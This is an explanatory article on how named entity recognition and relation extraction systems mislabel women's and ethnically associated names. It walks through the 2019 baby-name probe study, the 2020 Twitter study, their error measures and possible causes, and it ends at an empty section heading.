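# Gender differences in how language models label people's names

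## How software labels people and relations in text

Named entity recognition is the task of marking the spans of a text that name something and giving each span a type, such as person, place or organisation. In the sentence "Charlotte has changed a lot in ten years", "Charlotte" could mean a woman or the city in North Carolina. A typical system still has to label it, and will usually output either PERSON or LOCATION, not both.

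Search engines, question-answering systems and tools that redact names in documents build on this task. Since 2019, researchers have checked whether it works equally well on names borne mostly by women and names borne mostly by men. The first large test, *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019), found that leading systems almost always labelled "Charlotte" a location, even in sentences that only fit a person. "Women's names" and "men's names" are shorthand here for how a given population uses a name, and they do not establish any one person's gender. For example, *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that Andrea and Nicola tend to be given to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany.

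### From text to labels

A second task, relation extraction, finds which relation a text states between two entities. Its output is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama). *GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both tasks at once, which makes the steps easy to follow. The sentence "Charlotte Reed works for Siemens in Munich" serves as an example.

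1. The user supplies the sentence, a list of entity labels (person, organisation, location) and a list of relation labels (works for, born in).
2. The model turns every word and every label into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the input.
3. It scores each candidate span ("Charlotte", "Charlotte Reed", "Reed works" and so on) against each entity label, drops the spans that score below a threshold, and settles overlaps in favour of the higher score. "Charlotte Reed" comes out as a person, "Siemens" as an organisation, "Munich" as a location.
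4. It pairs each of these entities with each of the others, in both orders. Three entities give six pairs.
5. It scores every pair against every relation label and outputs the triples that score high enough, here (Charlotte Reed, works for, Siemens).

Step 4 uses only the entities kept in step 3. If the system fails to mark "Charlotte Reed", it can't pair her with another entity, so it can't extract any relation the sentence describes between them. Stepanov and colleagues cite such errors carrying over between steps as a reason to train the two tasks together, but their released model still builds pairs from entities it has already recognised.

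Large language models produce the same kind of result by a different method. They repeat the sentence piece by piece, adding brackets and labels around the names.

### What can go wrong, and how researchers count it

The system can give a name the wrong type, such as labeling Charlotte Reed as a location, or leave the name unmarked. It can also mark everyone correctly but miss the relation or assign the wrong one.

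How much each mistake matters depends on what the output is for. One use is to fill knowledge bases, large collections of triples that other software queries for facts. Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, illustrate the danger with two invented engineers, Beatrice and Ben. Both have Wikipedia articles that give their occupation, but the model extracts it only for Ben, so a program that looks up engineers in the resulting knowledge base will not find Beatrice. (A gap in a real knowledge base may have nothing to do with extraction. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, cite a count in which about 70% of the people in Wikidata were male and 20% female, but volunteers supply much of Wikidata.)

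Redaction is the other common case. Most modern redaction tools rely on named entity recognition, according to *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), and any name the tool misses stays readable. California now requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports without names or mentions of race. Software that redacts these reports has to distinguish the name "Will" from the verb, as Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) note in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. They count a report as a failure if the software misses a single item, and their own tool failed on 3.3% of reports. Their tool also removes place names, so if it mistook a woman named Charlotte for the city, it would probably still remove her name. In a knowledge base, the same mistake would leave her without an entry.

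To illustrate the measures, suppose a text mentions ten people by name and the system marks eight spans as PERSON, six of them correctly.

- **Recall**, the share of true cases that the system finds, is 6 out of 10, or 0.60.
- The **false negative rate**, the share of real names that it fails to mark, is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. It is always one minus recall.
- **Precision**, the share of the system's findings that are right, is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.
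- The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Papers often multiply it by 100.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that correctly marked one of ten names and marked nothing else would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.10, and an F1 score of only 0.18.

Suppose that five of the ten names were women's and five were men's, and that the system found two of the women's names and four of the men's. Recall is then 0.40 for women's names and 0.80 for men's, a difference which the overall figure of 0.60 does not show. The two false alarms (a ship and a brand of shoes, say) belong to neither group, so there is no obvious way to compute precision for each gender. Recall or the false negative rate is therefore a more natural choice for names, and Mansfield and colleagues report the false negative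 rate. Relations are easier to divide by gender. Gaut and colleagues could compute separate F1 scores because each of their sentences came from an article about a woman or a man. When a system extracts entities and relations together, as in *Zero-Shot End-to-End Relation Extraction in Chinese* (2025), precision and recall count whole triples.

Studies differ in what they count as a missed name. Mehrabi and colleagues report separate error rates for three groups: all names without a PERSON label, names with some other label, and names with no label at all. A single figure from another study may correspond to any of these.

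### Trained, adapted and zero-shot systems

The traditional way to build a recogniser is to train a system on thousands of sentences that people have labelled. The best-known collection, CoNLL-2003, has about 14,000 training sentences of news text and uses four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. A system trained on it can output only those four types.

From 2018 on, developers mostly started instead from a pretrained model, such as Google's BERT, which had already learned from a large body of general text. They then adapted it with the same kind of labelled examples. The model's behaviour with a name can therefore come from the general text, the labelled examples, or both.

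In zero-shot labelling, the user names the wanted labels at the time of use and gives no training examples for that task. This can be done with a large language model or a smaller specialised model, such as the one introduced in *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023), which compares each span of text with the labels the user types in. Zero-shot labelling is convenient but less accurate. The largest GLiNER model scored an F1 of 64.6 on CoNLL-2003 without training on labelled news, and 92.6 with it.

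The term "zero-shot" also overstates how new a type as common as person is to these models. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) found in *Familiarity* that some of the large datasets used to train such models contained more than 80% of the entity types in the tests. GLiNER was trained on roughly 45,000 passages labelled by ChatGPT, so it may have learned any errors ChatGPT made with names.

With training examples, large language models now do about as well on news as the older systems. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) measured an F1 of 93.9 on CoNLL-2003 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and cite 93.0 for BERT-MRC, a system built on BERT. Names left unmarked made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors but only 13.7% of Llama's, while names given the wrong type made up 29.0% and 38.2%. A test that counts only unmarked names could therefore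 make a newer model look better than it is. Llama's score fell to 63.2 on the same sentences when it had to give exact character positions instead of using brackets, so some apparent failures to recognise a name may be errors in counting characters.

### The name and the words around it

A recogniser has two sources of evidence for a label, the name itself and its context. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". The name is evidence because Nicholas is a common first name and "-ov" is a common ending of Slavic surnames. The context is evidence because only people abdicate, so a reader who had never seen either word would still know that they name a person. Similarly, in "My name is X", X is a person whatever word takes its place.

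Agarwal and colleagues hid each source in turn to test how well systems perform with only the other. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) did much the same for relation extraction. The F1 scores below are for BERT.

| Task and test data | Name and context | Name only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 |
| Entities, MUC-6 | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
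| Relations, TACRED | 68.3 | 46.6 | 57.0 |

When software labels entities, the name matters more than the context, though how much more depends on the text. In the MUC-6 test data, 35% of the people come right after a title such as "Mr.", against under 3% in CoNLL-2003, which probably partly explains why context works so well in MUC-6. Relying on the name isn't always a defect, because the rest of an ordinary news sentence often doesn't show what type of entity the name refers to. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases in which an older context-only system had failed, blanked out the word and asked people to supply its type. The people got 23.5% right.

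For relations, by contrast, context matters more than names. Peng and colleagues also replaced each name with its type, such as "person", and BERT's score barely changed (68.6). Most of the information the model had used from the names was therefore their type. This means an entity error can do damage in a second way. If software labels a person named Charlotte as a LOCATION, it is less likely to identify that person as someone's spouse.

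Much larger models still rely on how a name is spelled. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on rare but real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. Recall was 20–40% lower than for popular American first names. The test sentences deliberately allowed both readings, so the models had no decisive evidence and guessed from spelling, often wrongly for people with unusual names. Pham and colleagues did not set out to measure gender differences.

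### Swapping the name

Researchers use a name-swap test to find out how a name affects its label. They replace the X in a probe sentence, such as "X is a person", with one name after another and compare the labels. If the system labels "Thomas" a person and "Charlotte" a location, the name caused the change, because nothing else in the input differed.

The inference depends on two conditions. First, the system must give the same output for the same input, which language models do not always do; Pham and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could. Second, the right answer must not depend on the name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives a case where it does, because "What year was Adam Smith born?" and "What year was Bessie Smith born?" should get different answers. The sentence about Charlotte changing in ten years fails for a similar reason, since LOCATION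 would be a correct label there.

The test does not show that gender caused the change, because names also differ in other ways. Charlotte and Thomas differ in gender, but Charlotte is also a well-known city. Names differ in their ethnic associations, in how often they occur in the text a model learned from, and in their length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units. "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2. These properties are often correlated. Among 5,748 American first names, An and Rudinger found that men's names and White names were the most likely to be a single token for BERT. Gautam and colleagues add that names can also be associated with religion and class. In Germany, for example, the name Kevin suggests a lower social class.

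If replacing "Charlotte" with "Emily" changes the label from LOCATION to PERSON, gender cannot be the explanation, because both are women's names. Since labels can differ for other reasons, a single pair of names is no evidence about gender. Testing for a gender difference requires many men's and women's names, preferably matched on their other properties.

If software handles women's names worse than men's, that matters even if gender is not the cause. Mansfield and colleagues argue that if a tool often misses a name, and most people with that name belong to one group, members of that group face a higher privacy risk. An and Rudinger similarly argue that if token length turned out to be the main cause of unequal treatment, the treatment would still be unfair, but engineers might have a better idea of what to fix.

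## The 2019 test of census names in nine sentences

Mehrabi and colleagues took the names for their name-swap test of gender from a government list of American baby names. The list covers births from 1880 to 2018 and contains 67,698 different women's names and 41,475 different men's names. It also gives the number of babies who received each name each year.

The names come from applications for Social Security cards, though Mehrabi and colleagues call them census data. Many people born before 1937 never applied, so they are missing, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*. To protect privacy, the agency also leaves out names held by fewer than five people, as it explains in *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, so the test did not include the rarest names.

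Each name went into nine probe sentences:

1. X (the name alone)
2. X is going to school
3. X is at school
4. X is a person
5. X is eating food
6. X is going to grocery shop
7. X is going to work
8. X is a nurse
9. X is a doctor

The name alone shows how a system labels it without context, while "X is a person" states the correct label outright. Mehrabi and colleagues thought that "X is at school" might produce a larger gender gap, because men have historically received more education.

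None of the nine sentences contains a pronoun or any other sign of gender, so a system gives Jordan the same label in "Jordan is a person" whether the name came from the women's list or the men's. Any difference in error rates between the two lists must therefore come from which names parents give to girls and to boys, and how often.

The five systems were Flair, CoreNLP 3.9, and the small, medium and large English models of spaCy 2.1. All were free software from 2018 and 2019 that developers could use without further training. None was a large language model or built on BERT.

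### Counting names and counting people

For each year and each gender, Mehrabi and colleagues computed their three error rates (any error, wrong type and unmarked) in two ways. Let N be the set of one gender's names in one year, E the names in N that show the error in question, and freq(n) the number of babies who received the name n that year. Then:

unweighted error = (number of names in E) / (number of names in N)

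weighted error = (sum of freq(n) over the names in E) / (sum of freq(n) over the names in N)

Suppose a year's list has only four women's names, shared by 25,000 babies in total. The system labels one name, given to 12,940 babies, as a place. It correctly labels two others, given to 7,000 and 5,000 babies, as persons. It leaves the last name, given to 60 babies, unlabeled.

| Error | Names in E | Unweighted | Weighted |
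|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | label is not PERSON | 2/4 = 50% | 13,000/25,000 = 52% |
| Wrong type | label is something other than PERSON | 1/4 = 25% | 12,940/25,000 = 51.8% |
| Unmarked | no label | 1/4 = 25% | 60/25,000 = 0.24% |

The unweighted rate is the chance that a name picked at random from the list fails, and the weighted rate is the chance that a baby picked at random has a name that fails. If engineers fixed the errors on only the name with 60 bearers, the unweighted rate for any error would fall from 50% to 25%, while the weighted rate would fall from 52% to 51.8%.

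Someone who wants to know how many people a system will miss needs the weighted rate. But it can look excellent while the system fails on thousands of rare names, and a person with a rare name has as much reason to care about being missed as anyone else. The unweighted rate is better at exposing that problem. (The weights are also births in a single year. Those for 2018 describe newborns, who seldom appear in the news or in police reports, so the earlier years are a better guide to adults.)

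The any-error rate is the same as the false negative rate. The test does not measure precision because every probe sentence is about a person, so a system that labelled every capitalised word PERSON would get a perfect score.

### Higher error rates for women's names

Mehrabi and colleagues show their main results for the sentence "X is a person". They tested five systems for three types of error, which gives fifteen comparisons between women's and men's names. When they weighted names by number of bearers, the error rate was higher for women's names in all fifteen. Without weights, it was higher in all but four, and those four were close. "X is eating food" gave the same result with three close exceptions, and the remaining sentences followed a similar pattern. They plotted the rates year by year and did not give a single figure for the size of the gap, so the study is stronger evidence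 of the gap's direction than of its size.

In the 2019 test, bias meant a difference in error rates between the two groups, regardless of why the rates differed. This standard is known as statistical parity.

Flair, which relies heavily on the surrounding words, made fewer errors with each of the eight full sentences than with the bare name, but some of the other systems did better on the bare name. Adding "is a person" or "is going to work" seems to have made those systems less accurate. The bare name is an odd test, because LOCATION is a good answer to "Charlotte" on its own, yet the benchmark counts it as an error. "Charlotte is a person" removes that ambiguity, but sentences this short have other problems, discussed in a later section.

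### Updates that made some errors worse

Mehrabi and colleagues also ran the previous versions, spaCy 2.0 and CoreNLP 3.8, on "X is a person". Not every update made the results worse, but in the medium spaCy model, the weighted rate for any error rose from version 2.0 to 2.1, on average twice as much for women's names as for men's.

CoreNLP's overall error rate stayed the same, but the kind of error changed. Version 3.9 left slightly fewer names unmarked and gave more of them the wrong type, and this second change affected women's names more on average. Some examples:

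| Name | CoreNLP 3.8 | CoreNLP 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| June | unmarked | date |
| Isabel | unmarked | miscellaneous |
| Charlotte | location | city |
| Christian | unmarked | religion |
| Messiah | unmarked | title |
| Santiago | location | city |

The new label for June would even be an improvement for a redaction tool that removes dates as well as names, because the old version left the name readable.

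Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that the newer versions label more words because this raises their scores on ordinary test data, which contains plenty of places and organisations. Some of the extra labels fall on people's names. They call the resulting harm "version bias". If they are right, a developer who checks only the overall F1 score before updating could see an improvement and miss the harm.

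### Names that are also places

The most common names that Flair failed to label as persons in "X is a person" give a good idea of how it went wrong. Names are ranked here by their number of bearers in 2018.

| Women's name | Babies | Flair's label | Men's name | Babies | Flair's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 12,940 | location | Christian | 6,509 | miscellaneous |
| Sofia | 7,621 | location | Jordan | 4,646 | location |
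| Victoria | 7,089 | location | Roman | 4,364 | miscellaneous |
| Madison | 7,036 | location | Kaiden | 2,832 | location |
| Aurora | 4,785 | location | King | 2,579 | unmarked |

The five women's names belong to 39,471 babies and the five men's names to 20,930. Charlotte makes up about a third of the women's total, but even without it, the women's names belong to more babies than the men's.

All five women's names are also the names of cities. Of the men's names, Jordan is also a country, "Christian" and "Roman" are also adjectives, and "king" is a common noun. Only Kaiden has no obvious second meaning. The simplest explanation for nine of these ten errors is that Flair treated the name as another use of the same word, for both men's and women's names.

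Sofia allows a rough check. Sophia was the more common spelling for American girls in 2018, but it isn't among the top errors, so Flair must have labelled it a person. Both spellings are women's names and they sound the same, but only Sofia is the usual English spelling of the Bulgarian capital. (Sophia may also have been more common as a person's name in the text that Flair learned from, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

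Newer systems still confuse names in this way. Pham and colleagues tested language models on people's names that only resembled the names of other things, and even the strongest models missed or mislabelled up to 20% of them on average.

Even when ambiguous words cause the errors, women can still be affected more. Suppose a system labels every name as a place if a place of that name exists, and gets every other name right. If 6% of women and 3% of men have such names, the system misses twice as large a share of women as of men, even though it takes no account of gender. A researcher would find this gap by comparing all women with all men, but not by comparing only the women and men who share a name with a place, because the system misses all of them.

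Both results would be correct. Comparing within place names shows whether the system treats otherwise similar names differently by gender. Comparing everyone shows who ends up with the errors, which is what Mehrabi and colleagues set out to measure.

The table alone can't show that women's names are also place names more often than men's are, because it lists only the most common failures. That would require counting the places among all the names on each list, including those that Flair labelled correctly, which Mehrabi and colleagues did not do. Famous cities also can't easily explain the unweighted results, which give every name equal weight, because most names on a year's list are rare ones that few people would recognise as a place. Women's names still had the higher error rate in eleven of the fifteen unweighted comparisons, so something else may contribute to the gap among rare names.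 Later tests of privacy software measured the effect of second meanings more directly.

### Fewer women in the training text

Mehrabi and colleagues looked for another cause in the labelled text used to train these systems. They searched two collections, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5, for names from the baby-name list. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) notes that the spaCy 2.1 models were trained on OntoNotes 5.

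| Source | Women's names | Men's names | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby-name list, 1880–2018 | 67,698 | 41,475 | 62% |
| CoNLL-2003 training set | 1,810 | 2,506 | 42% |
| OntoNotes training set | 2,758 | 3,832 | 42% |

The table counts different names, not people. Women's names make up 62% of the baby-name list because American parents choose from a wider range of names for girls. If a collection of news mentioned women and men equally often, more than half of the different names in it would probably be women's. The CoNLL-2003 training set contains 6.0% of the men's names on the list and only 2.7% of the women's. For OntoNotes, the figures are 9.2% and 4.1%.

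The test portions of both collections have much the same imbalance, with women's names making up 42% to 44%. A weakness on women's names therefore has less effect on the overall score, which makes it easier to overlook.

Counts of mentions suggest an even larger imbalance. For *If you're de-biasing the model, it's too late*, an undated article that refers to the protests of 2020, Scale AI had people sort the names in CoNLL-2003 by the gender they are traditionally used for. Men's names appeared almost five times as often as women's. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) reports that over 80% of the entities in OntoNotes referred to by a gendered pronoun are male.

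These figures differ from the 42% partly because a count of different names includes a man's name only once, even if the news mentions him a hundred times. Mehrabi and colleagues may also have overcounted women. They describe counting the listed names that appeared in the data, which could include Charlotte the city, and they don't explain how they treated names on both lists.

The training data contained fewer women than men, but this does not prove that the shortage caused the errors. Charlotte, for example, is also the name of a city, and would still be ambiguous if the data were balanced. A direct test would change the training data, retrain the system and check whether the gap changes, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not retrain any system.

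Scale AI trained a spaCy model on part of CoNLL-2003 and tested it on names that had not occurred in training. The model was 5% more likely to miss a woman's name than a man's. The gap disappeared when the company added sentences with more than 400 other women's names and retrained the model.

The retraining experiment is better evidence of a cause than any count of names, because Scale AI changed the training data and left the model's design alone. But the new training data was larger as well as more balanced, and the retrained model also got better at finding men's names. A fairer comparison would have included a model trained on the same number of extra sentences about men. Scale AI also sells data labelling, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and the article doesn't report how many names the 5% is based on. The experiment makes it likely that unbalanced data can produce a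 gender gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in Flair, CoreNLP or the released spaCy models has that cause.

The shortage of women and the ambiguity of their names may also reinforce each other. If a system learns from news in which "Charlotte" is nearly always a city, LOCATION is a sensible guess. More articles about women named Charlotte would train it to use the surrounding words. A double meaning would then cause more errors for the group that the news covers less. But coverage can't fully explain the errors, since Flair also mislabelled Jordan and Christian, and men's names are plentiful in the training text. To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare women's and men's names that have no second meaning and occur equally often in the training data. Neither Mehrabi and colleagues nor Scale AI made that comparison.

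Researchers who spoke to the journalist Hayden Field for a OneZero article also doubted that adding names would be enough, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. One problem the summary mentions is that people determine their own gender, so sorting names into two groups to balance a dataset will misclassify some people.

### Later runs of the benchmark

Mehrabi and colleagues put their probe sentences online, along with the stored outputs of Flair, spaCy and CoreNLP and a script that analyses those outputs. Running the script on them reproduces results from 2019. Testing a current system requires running that system on the sentences.

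Nobody appears to have published a full rerun on newer releases of the five systems or on large language models. Scale AI came closest. It put the 100 most popular women's and men's names of each year into "NAME is a person" and ran its own spaCy model, before adding the extra women's names. The model did worse on women's names in every year, and much worse on names from after 1997, which the company attributes to the age of the Reuters articles in CoNLL-2003. The test repeats the main finding with popular names, one of the nine sentences and a model the company had built for the purpose.

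## The 2020 tests by gender and race together

The 2019 test compared all women's names with all men's names, so it could not show whether the gap was the same for Black women as for White women. In 2020 Shubhanshu Mishra, Sijun He and Luca Belli, researchers at Twitter, sorted names by both gender and ethnic or religious association. They report in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that systems recognised some groups' names better than others', and that gender made less difference than ethnic association.

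The 2020 tests used 123 first names in eight groups: women's and men's names with Black, Hispanic, Muslim or White associations, mostly from a United States perspective. As with gender, a first name does not establish a person's race, ethnicity or religion.

The researchers used name lists from the makers of ConceptNet, who publish a database of general knowledge about words as well as embeddings. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a page of blog posts from 2017, explains where the lists came from. The White and Black names come from an earlier study of word associations, the Hispanic names from US statistics on common names, and the Muslim names from baby-name websites. The compiler acknowledged that the Muslim list mixes religion with ethnicity and offered to replace it if anyone had a better source.

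Names like these suit a test of ethnic association because they are distinctive, but they are a poor sample of the names in each group. Many Black women in the United States are called Michelle, for example, which is on none of the lists.

### 217 million sentences from 120 templates

Most of the test sentences are adapted from the Winogender schemas, which Rudinger and colleagues wrote for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* to test how software resolves pronouns. The schemas are 120 handwritten templates, two for each of 60 occupations. Each template includes a person identified by occupation, a second person, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one template, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger.

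Mishra and colleagues put a name in all three places. The paramedic template produces sentences such as "Emily performed CPR on Jamel even though Fatima knew it was too late". These sentences no longer have a pronoun, so only the names suggest anyone's gender.

The paper gives the total as 217 million sentences, but its printed formula counts only the ways to choose three different names in order and leaves out the templates. The full calculation is:

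ordered triples of names = 123 × 122 × 121 = 1,815,726

sentences = 1,815,726 × 120 = 217,887,120

The total is therefore right and the formula incomplete. Order matters because Emily treating Jamel and Jamel treating Emily are different sentences.

Each name appears in about 5.3 million of these sentences, which gives a very stable measure of how a system handles a single name, such as Emily, in these templates. But each group has only about 15 names, so one name that a system always misses lowers its group's average by 6 to 7 percentage points.

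The templates are also rather artificial, so the researchers ran a second test on 289 real news sentences, replacing the person's name with each of the 123 names. They found differences between groups there too.

### An invented name as a control

Mishra and colleagues also tested a name they made up. A system can't have learned anything about such a name from its training text, so the result shows roughly how well the system labels names from context alone.

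Suppose, for illustration, that a system labels the invented name a person in 70% of sentences, Emily in 95% and Charlotte in 30%. What the system has learned about the word "Emily" helps it, but what it has learned about "Charlotte" makes it do worse than it would on a word it had never seen. Without the invented name as a control, a score of 30% could equally mean that the sentences were too vague for the system to recognize any name.

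The invented name is a useful but imperfect control for the 123 real names. It still has a capital letter and a spelling, and a system that reads words letter by letter may or may not process it like a real name. There was only one invented name, and a different one might have scored higher or lower.

### Comparing every name in a group

A name's accuracy here is the share of its occurrences that the system labels as a person. A group's average accuracy can hide differences between names. For example, four names average 75% if the system labels each one correctly 75% of the time, but also if it always labels three of them correctly and never recognizes the fourth as a person's name.

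Mishra and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of accuracy in each group, using a curve that statisticians call the empirical cumulative distribution function. For any accuracy x:

F(x) = (number of names in the group with accuracy x or lower) / (number of names in the group)

In the example with one name that is never found, F(0.5) is 1/4, because one of the four names has an accuracy of 50% or lower. In the example with four equally accurate names, F(0.5) is 0. A group whose curve stays low until close to 100% has few badly recognised names. Setting x to the invented name's accuracy gives the share of a group's names that are recognised no more accurately than a word the system has never seen.

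### A gender gap that changed direction

The averages on the Winogender sentences show how much the gender gap depended on the system and on the ethnic group:

| System | Names | Women's names found | Men's names found | Women's minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small model | White | 56% | 77% | −21 points |
| GloVe | Hispanic | 87% | 79% | +8 points |
| ConceptNet | Black | 70% | 84% | −14 points |

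"GloVe" and "ConceptNet" stand for recognisers that use those embeddings. The rows are examples of how much the results vary. Each row is for a different system, so comparing rows doesn't show the effect of ethnicity.

The 21-point gap in the spaCy row is large and in the same direction as the 2019 result. The 8-point gap in favour of Hispanic women is weaker evidence, since one or two names could produce it. ConceptNet's lists of Hispanic names include Victoria and Santiago, which are also cities, and in a group this small the result depends a good deal on which such names are in the women's list and which are in the men's.

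Mishra and colleagues concluded that the difference by gender was smaller than the difference by ethnic association. This describes the overall pattern, so a particular system could still have a large gender gap. The table also shows why pooling names across ethnic groups can mislead. If a system did 8 points better on Hispanic women's names than on Hispanic men's, and 8 points worse on White women's names than on White men's, a test with equal numbers of each would find no gender gap.

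### Why adjusted embeddings did not help

ConceptNet's makers had already adjusted its embeddings to reduce gender and ethnic bias, but recognition still differed by 14 points between Black women's and Black men's names.

The adjustment did work on the task its makers had in mind. ConceptNet describes a program that learns to score words as positive or negative. With ordinary GloVe embeddings, the program scored "My name is Emily" as positive and "My name is Shaniqua" as negative. The F-value, which measures how strongly name scores differed between ethnic groups (and is unrelated to the F1 score), fell from 13.0 with GloVe to 3.8 with the adjusted embeddings. Accuracy on ordinary positive and negative words rose from 95.0% to 97.5%.

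The makers first separated words that should carry a gender distinction, such as "mother", from words that should not, such as "programmer". They then changed the numbers for the second group to bring the distinction close to zero. They had no comparable data on ethnicity, so they instead weakened the link between words for ethnic groups and words of praise or blame.

Neither change has much to do with recognising names. Moving "Shaniqua" further from "criminal", or making "programmer" neutral, gives an entity recogniser no new evidence that "Shaniqua" is the kind of word that names a person.

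A more basic problem is that five of the 16 Black women's names were missing from ConceptNet's vocabulary, so they had no embedding to adjust. These five could account for the whole gap. If the system found the other eleven as often as it found Black men's names, 84% of the time, and the missing five about 39% of the time, the group's average would be 70%. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened, and the calculation would change if men's names were missing too.

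Mishra and colleagues used the August 2019 version, which was meant to reduce this problem. According to ConceptNet, many earlier users had skipped the recommended procedure for missing words, so their software couldn't represent those words. The new version included embeddings for more words, especially variants of known ones. Its makers also warned that one fairer component doesn't make a whole system fair, and told users to test their system's output.

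Missing names can cause trouble in other software too. Critics noticed that Perspective API, a Google-affiliated tool that rates how "toxic" a comment is, gave worse ratings to sentences with names such as DeShawn. The team behind the tool blamed the way it handled words outside its vocabulary. According to ConceptNet, that vocabulary included all the typical names of White Americans. If so, the vocabulary was already unequal before the software had learned any association with the names.

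Mishra and colleagues point to another possible explanation, that adjustment hides bias instead of removing it. They cite *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two methods of adjustment, including the one ConceptNet later extended. An algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two clusters, which matched the words' original associations 99.9% of the time before adjustment and 92.5% of the time afterwards. After adjustment, "nurse" was no longer close to plainly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

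This shows that gender information can survive adjustment, but not that it makes a recogniser miss women's names. The clustered words were lower-case vocabulary, so they didn't include ordinary names. For the Black women's names, the missing embeddings are the more direct explanation.

### Why ELMo varied least

Of the systems in the study, the one based on ELMo, a pretrained model from 2018, had the smallest differences between groups. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes two properties of ELMo that probably helped.

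GloVe has embeddings only for words in a fixed vocabulary, and a recogniser usually gives all other words the same placeholder. ELMo builds each word's embedding from its characters, so it can produce a separate embedding for a name that was never in its training text. If its training text included names such as Latoya and Natasha, the letters they share with Latisha may help ELMo handle that name too. Having a rare name would then be less of a disadvantage, which matters most for groups whose names are rare in the training text.

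ELMo's embeddings also depend on the whole sentence. GloVe gives "Charlotte" the same numbers in a story about a nurse and a story about traffic, so the rest of the recogniser has to distinguish the two uses. ELMo learned how words behave in context from about 30 million sentences, so its numbers for an unfamiliar name can already reflect that the name belongs to someone who performs CPR.

ELMo reads text as characters and takes context into account, while GloVe does neither, so comparing them can't show which property made the results more even. Flair, from the 2019 test, also does both, yet it mistook Charlotte for a place, which suggests that the combination doesn't prevent every kind of error. Knowing how a name is spelled helps with names that a system has rarely seen, but much less with a familiar word that has a second meaning.

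The more even results don't seem to come with lower overall accuracy. When Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a standard recogniser, its F1 score on CoNLL-2003 rose from 90.15 to 92.22.

### Few of the women's names in the training news

Mishra and colleagues also counted how often names from each group occur in the CoNLL-2003 training data. In total, the women's names occur 47 times and the men's names 323 times, almost seven times as often. There are about 60 names for each gender, so a woman's name occurs less than once on average and a man's name more than five times.

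The imbalance is larger than those Mehrabi and colleagues and Scale AI found in the same data. But a count based on 123 names depends heavily on the choice of names, and a few very common men's names could account for much of the difference.

A shortage of women's names in the training data fits the table's results for Black and White women, but not GloVe's better result on Hispanic women's names. The overall shortage may matter less than the information a system's embeddings already contain about the particular names.

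### How the result fits with the 2019 test

The Twitter study can look like a correction of the earlier one, since it found that gender mattered less than ethnicity. But the two tests differ in almost every part of their design:

| | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 67,698 women's and 41,475 men's | 123 in eight groups |
| How chosen | all names in the published US list of baby names | distinctive names for each group |
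| Weighting | by number of bearers, and unweighted | every name counts equally |
| Sentences | eight short sentences and the bare name | 120 templates with three names each, and 289 news sentences |
| Systems | Flair, CoreNLP and spaCy 2.1 | spaCy 2.1 and systems based on GloVe, ConceptNet and ELMo, among others |

Mehrabi and colleagues asked whether systems make more errors on women's names, and did not measure ethnicity. Their answer could be right even if error rates differ more by ethnicity than by gender. Their much longer, weighted list of names is also a better basis for estimating how many people the errors affect.

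The 2020 test shows more clearly than the 2019 test that "women's names" is too broad a category. Most Americans born in the period covered by the baby-name list were White, so common White names probably account for most of the weighted results from 2019. A weighted gap could therefore mostly reflect how systems treat White women's and White men's names. The small spaCy model, which was in both studies, did much worse on White women's names than on White men's, so the results agree on this point. Neither study shows whether the 2019 gap would be the same size, or even in the same direction, among Hispanic names alone.

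### What the study leaves open about later models

Mishra and colleagues left out BERT, which many developers were already using by 2020, because it splits names into pieces and their comparison was based on whole words. Their results for ELMo therefore don't establish how BERT or later pretrained models treat the same names.

Some evidence on later models comes from Denmark. *Accuracy is not all you need* reports that Danish models were fairly robust to the gender of names, but every model did significantly worse on Muslim names. Lassen, Almasi and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting intersectionality in NER models*, also studied gender and ethnicity together in Danish. *New study*, an announcement from their research centre, the Center for Humanities Computing in Aarhus, describes a test of ten models on the names of majority and minority women and men. Only DaCy Large and ScandiNER recognised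 the groups' names equally well by the researchers' criteria. Both are adapted from pretrained models of the same broad family as BERT, which split names into pieces, so splitting names does not by itself rule out equal treatment.

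## Gender and the relations extracted about people

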